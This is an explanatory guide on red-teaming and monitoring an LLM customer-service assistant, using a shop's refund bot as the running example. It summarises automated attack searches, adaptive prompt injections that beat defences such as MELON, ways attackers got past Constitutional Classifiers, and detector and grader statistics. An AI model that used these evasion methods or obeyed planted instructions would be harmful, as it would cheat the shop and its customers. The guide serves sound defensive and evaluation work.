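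OpenAI announced the successor, GPT-Red, in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). OpenAI trained GPT-Red together with varied defending models, using as much computing power as some of its largest runs of this kind. The company reports that on its hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol fails one-sixth as often as its best production model did four months earlier. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 Sol, so the improvement may be smaller against an attacker that uses different methods.

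Google also uses automated attackers to look for harmful answers. Its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes a game in which attacking models try to provoke bad responses and judging models score them, producing thousands of useful examples an hour. The rate of dangerous-content violations found this way fell from 38.3% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 26.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Helpfulness violations also fell, from 9.5% to 6.6%, which suggests that the newer model was not simply refusing more.

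In the report's security tests, which model looked safer depended on the method of attack, so a red team needs more than one. One method, beam search, adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that make the model more likely to comply. It extracted private data from Gemini 2.5 Flash in 4.2% of 500 test scenarios, and from the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 63.8%. Another method, which refines persuasive text and drops the weaker versions, succeeded 53.6% of the time against Flash and 30.8% against Pro.

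These searches can be cheap. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 to develop a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Longer searches seem to help more against recent models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust defender. As the defender, it resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker was limited to 150 queries, but only 66% at the maximum budget. For the shop, 40 scenarios with 150 attempts each would cost about £480, plus the cost of the attacking model.

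The red team can make better use of that budget by telling the attacker how the defences work. MELON, one of the defences in the table, runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model makes the same tool call again, MELON treats the call as the result of planted instructions. On Llama 3.3 70B, Nasr and colleagues' search beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked and 95% when it had full knowledge.

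Searching for attacks is a poor use of money when an attack can't affect the result. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that plan every tool call before the model reads any untrusted text, because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These defences suit only a limited range of tasks. The shop likewise doesn't need a search to test its £100 cap, and can spend the budget on testing controls that depend on the model's behaviour.

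### Giving the hard cases to people

When a search program finds no successful attack in a scenario, the system may be secure, or the program may have got stuck. The red team should pass these scenarios to human testers, along with the attacks that almost worked and a description of the defences.

Nasr and colleagues compared human testers with an automated search program by holding a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the program attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours people because it combines the successes of many participants but counts only a single run of the program. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the program did. One skilled tester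 may therefore be about as effective as one search. OpenAI's results on Atlas also show that a program can find strategies that human testers have missed.

A returns clerk can add tricks that customers already use, such as photographing a neighbour's broken kettle or claiming a refund from both the shop and their bank. A person may also notice a harm that nobody has listed, whereas the program works only toward the goals it is given.

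The testers should produce a working attack and an explanation of why it works. The attack goes into the regression set, and the explanation gives the automated attacker a new place to start. Human testing is expensive and slow, and its results depend on who does it. Shi and colleagues found their first successful attacks by hand, but could not keep testing that way as new models arrived.

### Comparing results when the attacker changes

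A changing attacker makes results harder to compare. If the search succeeds in 8 of 40 scenarios in March and 15 in April, the shop may have become weaker or the attacker stronger. *Gemini 2.5* similarly acknowledges that updates to the datasets in Google's release tests can make strict comparisons between models difficult. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* found earlier adaptive attacks hard to compare because few came with code that others could run.

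The shop can deal with this by running two tests side by side. One is a frozen set, a dated copy of the regression set that nobody edits. The other is a fresh search with a fixed budget. The budget has to cover the version of the attacking model, its instructions, the grader, the number of attempts per scenario and the number of restarts. Suppose the results are:

| Test | March system | April system |
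|---|---|---|
| Frozen set of 200 attacks | 10 succeed | 4 succeed |
| Fresh search, 40 scenarios, 150 attempts each | Succeeds in 8 | Succeeds in 15 |

If these differences are larger than chance would explain, the April system resists known attacks better, but new ones have become easier to find. Running only one of the tests would have missed one of these changes. Both could happen in the same month if an engineer blocked some familiar wordings and a manager deleted a useful rule from the prompt.

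When the shop switches to a stronger attacker, it should run the old and new attackers once against the same system. If the old one succeeds in 15 scenarios and the new one in 24, the increase comes from the attacker, and 24 becomes the baseline for later tests. To ensure the old attacker is still available for this comparison, the shop could use an open model and save a copy of the weights, because a vendor might retire a closed one.

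The frozen set also becomes less informative if engineers study its contents to make repairs. Google withholds the prompts for its release tests from the model's developers and gives them only general findings. The shop could do the same with half of its set.

Shi and colleagues provide another reason to keep both tests. In 8 of their 24 combinations of attack and defence, attacks developed on the undefended model worked better than attacks developed against the defence itself. A fresh search alone would have underestimated the danger in those 8 cases. They suspect that some defences give the search misleading feedback while leaving the weakness in place.

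### Grading the request and the response separately

Sometimes the harm is in the assistant's reply, so records of tool use can't show whether an attack worked. How serious the reply is then depends on the request. For example, a shop's assistant can properly tell customers which address it has for their own orders when they ask, but revealing the address for someone else's order is a data breach.

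Scale AI, which sells red teaming, has a scoring system for this problem in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often ask for the same things. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains that graders score the request before they see the reply, because a dangerous reply can make the same request look more malicious than a harmless one would. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply.

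The two scores together determine how serious a finding is. If the model writes a working vulnerability scanner, the finding is medium severity when the user wanted to check their own code and critical when the user named a target. Graders score the conversation as a whole because an attacker can ask for a harmful tool in harmless-looking pieces. They also test for excessive refusals by writing four versions of a request on one topic and checking that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

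In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts, and it published the results in November. A language model judged a reply to be a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which was open, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the two best were below 1%.

These percentages come from that single judgement and don't measure how serious the violations were. Each prompt was also a single message, although Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model the way attackers use it, as an agent that writes and runs code. A vendor's score below 1% on such a test would give the shop little evidence about whether a long conversation could end in an improper refund.

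For its own tests, the shop could have one grader label each request as allowed, doubtful or forbidden under its policies, and a second grader record what the assistant gave away. The shop would then also count it as a failure if the assistant refused a refund for a kettle that really was broken.

### Choosing tools

Several free tools can do parts of this work, and they differ mainly in how much the red team has to build. Garak, a scanner maintained by NVIDIA, sends a large library of ready-made attacks to a model and uses automatic detectors to judge the replies, which makes it suitable for a quick first look. PyRIT, from Microsoft, gives programmers components for sending messages, rewriting them, scoring replies and storing results. A team can combine these into an automated attacker that holds long conversations.

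Promptfoo is the best match for repeated testing. The user describes the application in a settings file, and the tool generates attacks by category and saves them. Promptfoo's *Detecting Model Drift with Red Teaming* suggests replaying the saved attacks every day and generating new ones weekly or monthly. It warns that regenerating the tests adds variation that can hide a real change or look like one. The tool can also stop a software release if the attack success rate exceeds a threshold (15% in the documentation's example). The shop should set a separate limit for each claim, because the same overall rate of 15% could come from rude replies or from improper payments.

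For all three, the shop has to write its own refund scenarios and connect the testing tool's grader to its refund records. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) argues that attacks on a banking chatbot must concern banking, or the success rate can mislead. Similarly, a support assistant could refuse hundreds of requests about weapons and still issue a refund to the wrong person.

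## Telling a real change from chance

A red team that makes 300 attempts before an update and 300 after it will often get different results even if the update changed nothing. Suppose none of the first 300 succeeds and four of the second 300 do. If the update had no effect, each success was equally likely to come before or after it, so all four would come after it about one time in 16. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the update made the assistant easier to attack. The 300 failed attempts before the update also don't prove that the assistant was safe then.

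### What a clean result allows

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a true rate of 1%, 300 attempts all fail with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At any higher rate, this would happen even less often, so testers call 1% the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same answer. For the shop's 200 failed attempts in March, the bound is 1.5%.

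Even a 1% success rate gives a persistent attacker about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one success in 100 independent attempts.

When some attempts succeed, the tester needs a lower bound as well. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses the Wilson interval for rates of unsafe answers:

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where r is the measured rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 6 successes in 200 attempts, it runs from 1.4% to 6.4%.

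Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defends clean results against critics who consider them nearly worthless. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a tester needs 299 attempts if the true success rate is 1%, about 3,000 if it is one in 1,000, and about 30,000 if it is one in 10,000. At the shop's 8p per attempt, 30,000 attempts would cost £2,400. If the shop can't tolerate a failure even that rare, it would do better to spend the money on a limit in code.

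The bound also covers only attacks like the ones in the test, and a weak attacker can fail against almost any system. Kaur therefore recommends measuring how often the attacker succeeds against a system known to be vulnerable. The shop could delete the refund rules from its mirrored copy and run its search program against that copy. Suppose the program breaks a weak assistant in 90% of searches and an acceptable one in 10%. A failed search then divides the odds that the assistant is weak by nine, because 10% of searches fail against a weak assistant and 90% fail against an acceptable one. If the program also breaks acceptable assistants in 85% of searches, perhaps because its grader counts harmless replies as breaks, a failed search reduces the odds by only a third.

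### Counting the same thing on both sides

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates should be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and the measurements are accurate.

The main example of the first problem is an earlier study that reported a 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for a rival called GCG. The study generated 392 responses to each harmful request with its own method and picked the most promising one, but generated only one with GCG. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The extra tries could therefore explain much of the gap.

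Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, an open model, 50 times each at a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 published attack methods had scored 88% on the same model, but with a different grader, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Some requests were also poor tests. Only one of the ten meant to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities clearly did so.

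The shop avoids this problem when it compares March with April because it has already set limits on messages and attempts. It still can't put a rate per attempt in the same column as a rate per scenario in which the attacker had 150 attempts.

### How many attempts a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a change of a given size. Testers often aim for 80%, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The 5% is "two-sided" if it covers apparent rises and falls together. For two separate samples, the number of attempts needed on each side is roughly

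n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 2% to 5%, the formula gives about 585, and a slightly more exact version gives about 590. Both sides together would cost the shop about £95.

With only 200 attempts on each side, the shop would detect that rise about 37% of the time, so a result of "no significant change" would be very weak evidence that no such rise had occurred.

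Smaller changes take many more attempts to detect. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 attempts on each version. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670, and that AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, has a 23% chance of detecting it. If none of those 520 requests succeeds, they are enough to bound one model's rate below 1%, so a test large enough to check one version can be too small to compare two.

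Chishti and colleagues ran each prompt three to five times. They say they set their pass thresholds by intuition, and they leave open how many runs are enough. To calculate that number with the formula, someone first has to decide how large a change matters. In the shop, the manager who set the tolerated rate makes that decision.

### Comparing the same attacks before and after

The shop can get more from the same number of attempts by replaying identical attacks. Suppose it runs 500 different attacks once before an update and once after:

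| | Succeeds after | Fails after |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds before | 30 | 6 |
| Fails before | 18 | 446 |

The success rate has risen from 36 in 500 to 48 in 500. A test that treats these as two unrelated samples gives a p-value of about 0.17, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 17% of the time.

The exact McNemar test ignores the 476 attacks that ended the same way both times and looks only at the 24 that changed. If the update had no effect, each of these was equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. *EvoUndo* (2026), a paper on AI agents that modify their own software, gives the calculation as

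p = 2 × Pr[X ≤ min(b, c)]

where b and c are the numbers of changes in each direction and X is the number of heads in b + c fair tosses. Here b is 18 and c is 6. Six or fewer heads in 24 tosses has a probability of 0.0113, and doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives about 0.023. The shop now has fairly good evidence that the update made these attacks more likely to succeed.

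Pairing helps because attacks differ greatly in difficulty, and the unpaired test treats those differences as noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the gain "free" because it requires no extra questions.

For the earlier upgrade that fixed 8 weaknesses and introduced 4, the test gives a p-value of 0.39, so luck could easily explain the apparent improvement. But if one of the 4 new weaknesses reliably lets an attacker extract another customer's address, the shop has to fix it regardless of the p-value.

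*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined whether signals that take little compute, such as the old model's confidence and how far the new model's output had shifted, can predict which cases an update will break. None worked everywhere, so an operator still has to replay its attacks after an update.

### Counting changed outcomes

*RADE* measures outcome drift with a statistic D, the share of requests whose outcome changed. For the 500 attacks, D is 24/500, or 4.8%. D misses changes within an outcome, such as a refund that rises from £20 to £90. It also ignores direction. It would still be 4.8% if 12 attacks had newly succeeded and 12 had newly failed, so it can't show whether the assistant has become safer.

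McNemar's test has the opposite weakness. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of fairness in medical AI agents, explains that changes in opposite directions cancel out in the test. If an update makes 12 attacks in Polish succeed and 12 in English fail, the test detects no change, although Polish-speaking attackers have gained 12 working methods. The shop should therefore use both measures and break the results down by type of attack.

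Some changed outcomes are noise. If an attack succeeds with probability p on every run, the results of two runs will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). If 40 of the 500 attacks work half the time, the shop should expect about 20 changed outcomes from those alone, even with no update. The same-day rerun described earlier measures this noise.

### Why repeated runs are not independent evidence

The shop could reach 300 attempts by running 300 different attacks once each or 30 attacks ten times each. The second option gives much less evidence about attacks in general, because ten runs of one attack share its wording, its goal and whatever weakness it exploits. If the first run fails, the other nine will probably fail too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that treating the runs as independent understates the uncertainty by a factor of up to the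 square root of the number of runs per attack. For ten runs, that is a factor of up to about three.

A standard way to estimate the loss is to divide the number of attempts by the design effect:

effective attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs per attack and ρ, the correlation between them, goes from 0 for unrelated runs to 1 for runs that always agree. With ten runs and ρ = 0.5, the 300 attempts are worth about 55. With ρ = 1, they are worth 30, and if all of them failed, the upper bound on the success rate would be 9.5% instead of 1%. A clean result gives the tester no way to estimate ρ, because every run had the same outcome, so the cautious choice is to count only distinct attacks.

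The same problem affects attacks that are close variants of one another. Miller found that a reading test with several questions per passage had a true margin of error three times the simple estimate. For repeated runs, he recommends averaging them into one score per question and calculating the uncertainty across questions. The shop can do the same with attacks, and to compare results before and after a change, it can take the difference between each attack's two averages.

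Extra runs still help show how often a particular attack works. In Miller's illustration, where questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, two runs per question reduce the variance, which is proportional to the square of the margin of error, by a third compared with one run, and four runs reduce it by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. New attacks are a better use of the money, especially if the shop has few groups of them. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a minimum of about 50 groups for the usual correction. It reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests that should raise false alarms 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time.

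With an automated attacker, the natural unit to count is the whole search on one scenario. Each attempt builds on the last, so Kaur counts an expert's hundred linked attempts as one trial. The shop's search, with 150 attempts on each of 40 scenarios, is therefore 40 trials, not 6,000. In the earlier example, that search succeeded in 8 scenarios in March and 15 in April. If the 15 include all 8 from March, McNemar's test gives p = 0.016. If they include only 2 of the 8, it gives p = 0.17. The totals are the same in both cases, so the shop has to keep the result for each scenario.

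Published figures don't always show how often a model gives bad responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were bad. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that can draw a bad response (between 0.3% and 3.1%), but not the share of responses that are bad, and responses are what users receive.

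### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

These calculations assume that the grader is always right. That is nearly true when it checks the refund tool's records, but a language model often has to judge whether a reply revealed too much, and it can be wrong. A grader's sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that it labels as successes, and its specificity is the share of failed attacks that it labels as failures.

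Suppose the true attack success rate is 2%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. In 1,000 attempts, the grader correctly flags 18 of the 20 real successes and wrongly flags about 29 (3%) of the 980 failures. The measured rate is about 4.7%, more than double the true rate, and most of the reported successes are false. When real successes are rare, even a small false positive rate can produce more false flags than correct ones.

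Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here it gives (0.0474 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0174 / 0.87, or 2%. People estimate the sensitivity and specificity by labelling a sample of conversations that the grader has also judged. Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty from this sample, which can be large, in the final margin of error. If the shop labels 100 real successes and 100 failures, the range around its corrected estimate of 2% runs from zero to about 6%. With 1,000 labelled failures instead of 100, the range narrows to about 0.1% to 4%. At low success rates, most of the labelling effort should therefore go into failed attacks.

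A person could instead read the 47 flagged conversations and discard the false alarms. This is probably easier for the shop, although it would still miss the two successes that the grader didn't flag.

Grader errors also make changes harder to detect. With this grader, a true rise from 2% to 5% looks like a rise from 4.7% to 7.4%. To detect it with 80% power, the shop would need about 1,300 attempts on each side instead of 590.

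### When the system or the grader changes

The correction can fail if the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on different versions' replies. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true attack success rate, 50%, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. Its mistakes are mostly missed successes on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second, so it measures 46% for the first and 60% for the second. An update to the shop's assistant could cause this problem by making its refusals longer and more apologetic, if the grader mistakes some of them for compliance.

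Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using one set of grader error rates for two models can reverse which model appears better. In a test on biology questions, the corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler measures a grader's quality by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For one grader, J was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. The correction divides by J, so a low J magnifies errors in the estimates. The shop should label some replies from both versions and compare J before applying one correction to both.

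A change to the grader can look like a change to the system. If the specificity of the shop's grader falls from 97% to 95%, the measured rate rises from 4.7% to 6.7% while the true rate stays at 2%. This can happen without warning, because the grader may also be a vendor's model behind an endpoint. The tests described earlier for a changed endpoint also apply to the grader.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) proposes having the grader regularly re-score a fixed set of items that people have already scored. Changes in the product can't affect these items, so if the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores shifts, the grader must have changed. When alarms about the product and the grader go off close together, Li attributes them to the grader, because a faulty grader makes the evidence against the product unreliable.

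Li tested the method on ratings of chatbot answers and of summaries, with 200 stored items and one of them rescored after every five new items. Replacing one version of Google's Gemini with another as the grader triggered the grader alarm in all 60 runs on the answers and 50 of 60 on the summaries. With 50 stored items and rescoring a quarter as often, the swap triggered the alarm in only 4 of 60 runs on each. The replacement grader was more lenient, so the swap could not have caused a false alarm about falling quality. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test, and at the most cautious setting the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the answers.

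The shop compares batches of conversations, so it can use a simpler check. It saves the March transcripts and has the same grader score them again alongside the April ones. If the March rate differs from the one first recorded, the grader has changed. The shop also needs to update its labels when the returns policy changes, because a refund that was forbidden in March may be allowed in April.

### Testing every week

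A test with a 5% false alarm rate is reasonable for a single comparison. If the shop runs the test every week for a year and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%, and the shop should expect two or three. Checking more often makes this worse. Li applied an ordinary test after every new observation and got a false alarm in 75% of the answer streams in which nothing had changed.

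The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the 52 tests and act only on p-values below about 0.001. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year below 5%, but detecting a rise from 2% to 5% then takes about 1,280 attempts on each side. The result from the 500 paired attacks, with p = 0.023, would no longer meet the threshold.

Testing several claims after one update raises the same problem. Holm's method is less strict than dividing 0.05 equally among the claims, and the software library *evalci* (2026) can apply it automatically. With four claims, the method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is too large. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, only the first counts as a change, because 0.02 is greater than 0.05/3 (about 0.0167).

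A sequential test suits weekly monitoring better because it accumulates evidence and lets the shop check the results at any time. One kind works like a series of bets. Suppose the shop tolerates a 2% attack success rate and wants to know if the rate has reached 5%. It starts with an imaginary £1 and multiplies it by 0.05/0.02 = 2.5 after each successful attack and by 0.95/0.98 ≈ 0.969 after each failure. If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × 0.969 = 1, so the bets are fair. A series of fair bets that starts with £1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The shop can therefore raise an alarm at £20 and keep the total risk of a false alarm at or below 5%.

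With 100 attempts a week, a week with 5 successes multiplies the stake by about 5.1, so two such weeks in a row take it from £1 to £26 and trigger the alarm. A normal week with 2 successes multiplies it by 0.3. After several normal months, so little is left that a new problem would take far too long to trigger the alarm. The shop can avoid this by splitting the £1 into 52 equal parts and starting a new bet with one of them each week. The total is still a fair bet, but the alarm now comes after four or five bad weeks instead of two.

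*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this trade-off between false alarms and delay as the central problem of monitoring. Running more attempts reduces the delay. With 300 attempts a week, at a cost of £24, and 15 successes in each bad week, the alarm would come in the second bad week.

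## Recording and detecting attacks

Suppose the shop's accounts show two refunds for the same kettle, paid to different customers. No red-team test was under way, so this may be a real attack. The payment record contains an amount and a time, but it doesn't show whether the assistant was misled by a customer or a hostile review, or whether a clerk made a mistake. To find out, the blue team has to reconstruct the conversation from records the system made at the time.

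### What to record

| Record | What the blue team can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Time, session number, customer account, and the login each tool used | Who asked for the refund, and what else that account did |
| The full text sent to the model, with the prompt version | Whether a rule was missing that day |
| The model name requested and returned, and any fallback | Which model approved the refund |
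| Retrieved passages, with each document's author and upload date | Whether a hostile review reached the model, and who posted it |
| Tool calls, with their arguments and results | Which order the assistant looked up, and what the tool paid |
| Filter decisions, with scores and thresholds | How close the filter came to stopping the attack |
| The reply | What the assistant promised or revealed |

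The log should include the arguments of each tool call, because they are often the best evidence of an attack. A refund tool, for example, may run hundreds of times a week, and only the order number in the call shows that a particular refund was on somebody else's order. The log should also keep a copy of each retrieved passage, because an attacker who hides instructions in a review can delete it as soon as the attack has worked. The filter needs to log the messages it lets through as well as the ones it blocks. Otherwise the blue team can't tell a message that passed from one that never reached the filter.

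The website, the search program, the model vendor and the payment company each hold part of this record. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as one barrier to monitoring AI systems. The shop can join its records by creating a session number when a conversation starts and attaching it to every later record, including the refund's payment reference. It also has to synchronize its servers' clocks, because if one runs two minutes fast, the log may show a refund before the message that caused it.

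A log this complete is a privacy risk because it contains addresses, complaints and whatever else customers type. Removing names helps only partly, since according to research cited by Rao and colleagues, timestamps and activity details can identify a person even when an account identifier alone would not. But deleting everything quickly destroys evidence. Anthropic discovered one of its 2026 incidents about seven months late, and an operator that deletes its logs after 30 days could not have investigated it. As a compromise, the shop might delete ordinary conversations after 30 days but keep the full record for a year if a session included a refund or an alert.

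A shared log format would make the records easier to combine, but the main candidate is unfinished. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises monitoring data, publishes common names for fields such as the model requested and the tools called. It moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). Some names have already changed. Greptime (2026) lists a new name for the vendor field in version 1.37, details of tool calls in 1.38 and retrieval in 1.40. By default, existing software keeps the names it was already using (OpenTelemetry, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*), so two programs in the same organisation may log the same fact under different names. The organisation can still adopt the format if it fixes the version and tests its alerts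 before each upgrade.

### Fixed rules

Detectors search these records or live traffic for signs of an attack. A detector's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags.

The simplest detector is a fixed rule that flags anything matching a prewritten pattern, such as a known hostile phrase. Rules take very little computation, and staff can see exactly why one fired, but they miss attacks that use new wording. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which tests its own detection tool on three outside benchmarks, reports that pattern matching catches at most 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections.

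Rules can compete with trained classifiers at detecting attacks. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, planted instructions for AI reviewers in business contracts and compared five rules with 11 trained classifiers. The rules caught 22% of the planted instructions and flagged 0.3% of 683 unaltered contracts. No classifier caught more of the instructions while also flagging fewer unaltered contracts.

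### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier is a model, usually a small one, that has learned from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives each new text a score and raises an alert if the score is above a threshold the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 classifiers on the text that tools return to an assistant. The text came from simulated customer service for a retailer and an airline, and from simulated office work. Liu first ran the tools with no attack present, so any alarm was false. For the retailer, Liu then planted instructions in product names, which a seller on a marketplace could write.

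The table shows five of the classifiers. The two false-alarm columns use each classifier's default threshold, and the two attacks-caught columns use a threshold that limits false alarms to 1%. The last column comes from Heimann and colleagues' contracts.

| Classifier | Harmless tool results flagged, customer service | Attacks caught, customer service | Attacks caught, office work | Harmless contracts flagged |
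|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.7% | 100% | 82.2% | 15.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.0% | 90.8% | 73.8% | 5.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.0% | 57.9% | 69.4% | 1.0% |
| PIGuard | 11.0% | 52.7% | 2.1% | 8.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 66.9% | 10.1% | 0.5% | 60.6% |

False alarms interrupt honest customers if the system drops whatever the classifier flags. ProtectAI v2 would have stopped 80% of the harmless customer-service tasks. PIGuard gave its highest possible score, 1.00, to a message confirming that a password had been updated.

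PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on another benchmark, BIPIA, because its training data included more than 1,000 examples in BIPIA's format. Training on an attack's wording helped much less than training on similar surrounding text. In the customer-service test, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks whose instructions were in its training data and 55.8% of those whose instructions were not. The shop should therefore test any classifier on its own order records and reviews. Liu used fixed attacks, so adaptive ones would probably lower these detection rates.

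Harmless text that resembles an attack is a common cause of false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested classifiers on innocent prompts containing words typical of injections. One classifier, Granite, wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports false alarms on 5.7% of harmless retrieved passages, mostly where a document contained language resembling instructions. A shop's kettle manuals, which consist mostly of instructions, could cause the same false alarms.

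*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (July 2025) found that specialised filters on the market sometimes caught almost no harmful questions when the user asked them directly or encoded them in a simple way. It concluded that detection needs the general abilities of a large language model. A year later, *BELLS-O* (2026) found a smaller gap between specialised filters and general models. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, caught 92.4% of harmful requests ending in an adversarial suffix, a string of characters chosen to confuse a model. GPT-5.2, used as a filter, caught 94.5%. Lakera Guard did better on requests disguised with ASCII characters, catching 43.1% against GPT-5.2's 11.6%. LLM Guard, an open-source filter, caught all of the ASCII requests but only 0.8% of those with suffixes.

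False alarm rates on ordinary prompts are lower. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which presents a competing system, measured 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 0.1% for Llama Guard 4.

A second classifier can catch attacks that the first misses. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026), Llama Guard flagged 37 of 49 inputs that a program had tuned until a different classifier scored them as safe. In a separate trial, an attacker with full access to two related classifiers got past both on 11 of 20 prompts. The second classifier is therefore most useful while attackers don't know about it.

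### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system in which one classifier checks the user's message and another checks the answer as the model produces it. A language model generates the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. When the policy changes, engineers can edit the description and generate new examples.

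*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers got past the original system. They split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or got the model to answer in code words that made no sense without the question. The successor partly addresses these attacks by judging each answer together with the question that prompted it.

The system saves computing power by working in two stages. First, a probe applies a simple formula to numbers that the model already computes while writing its answer. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines both scores. In a trial on Anthropic's live traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with the 0.38% that Anthropic had reported for the older system. Some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks, so the false alarm rate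 could be lower than 0.05%. However, the improvement is smaller than it looks, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older system flagged only 0.073%.

In 1,736 hours of testing, red teamers made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older system. At that rate, they would find 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The count alone is therefore modest evidence of an improvement. No red teamer found one method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

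The questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A system trained on that subject won't detect a refund to the wrong customer, so the shop needs its own detectors even if its vendor runs a similar system.

### A model that reviews whole sessions

A language model can read a complete conversation, including the tool calls, and judge whether the assistant did something the customer was not entitled to. It can catch a trick spread over ten messages that each look harmless, which a filter that reads one message at a time would miss. *SoK* (2025), a survey of such defences, found that those working on whole sessions tended to raise fewer false alarms. However, a review that runs overnight cannot stop a refund that was paid earlier that day.

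The reviewing model also reads the attacker's text, so it may be vulnerable to injection too. In the survey's test of 203 injections, none diverted a model-based filter from its task, but the filters' ability to detect them was "modest at best".

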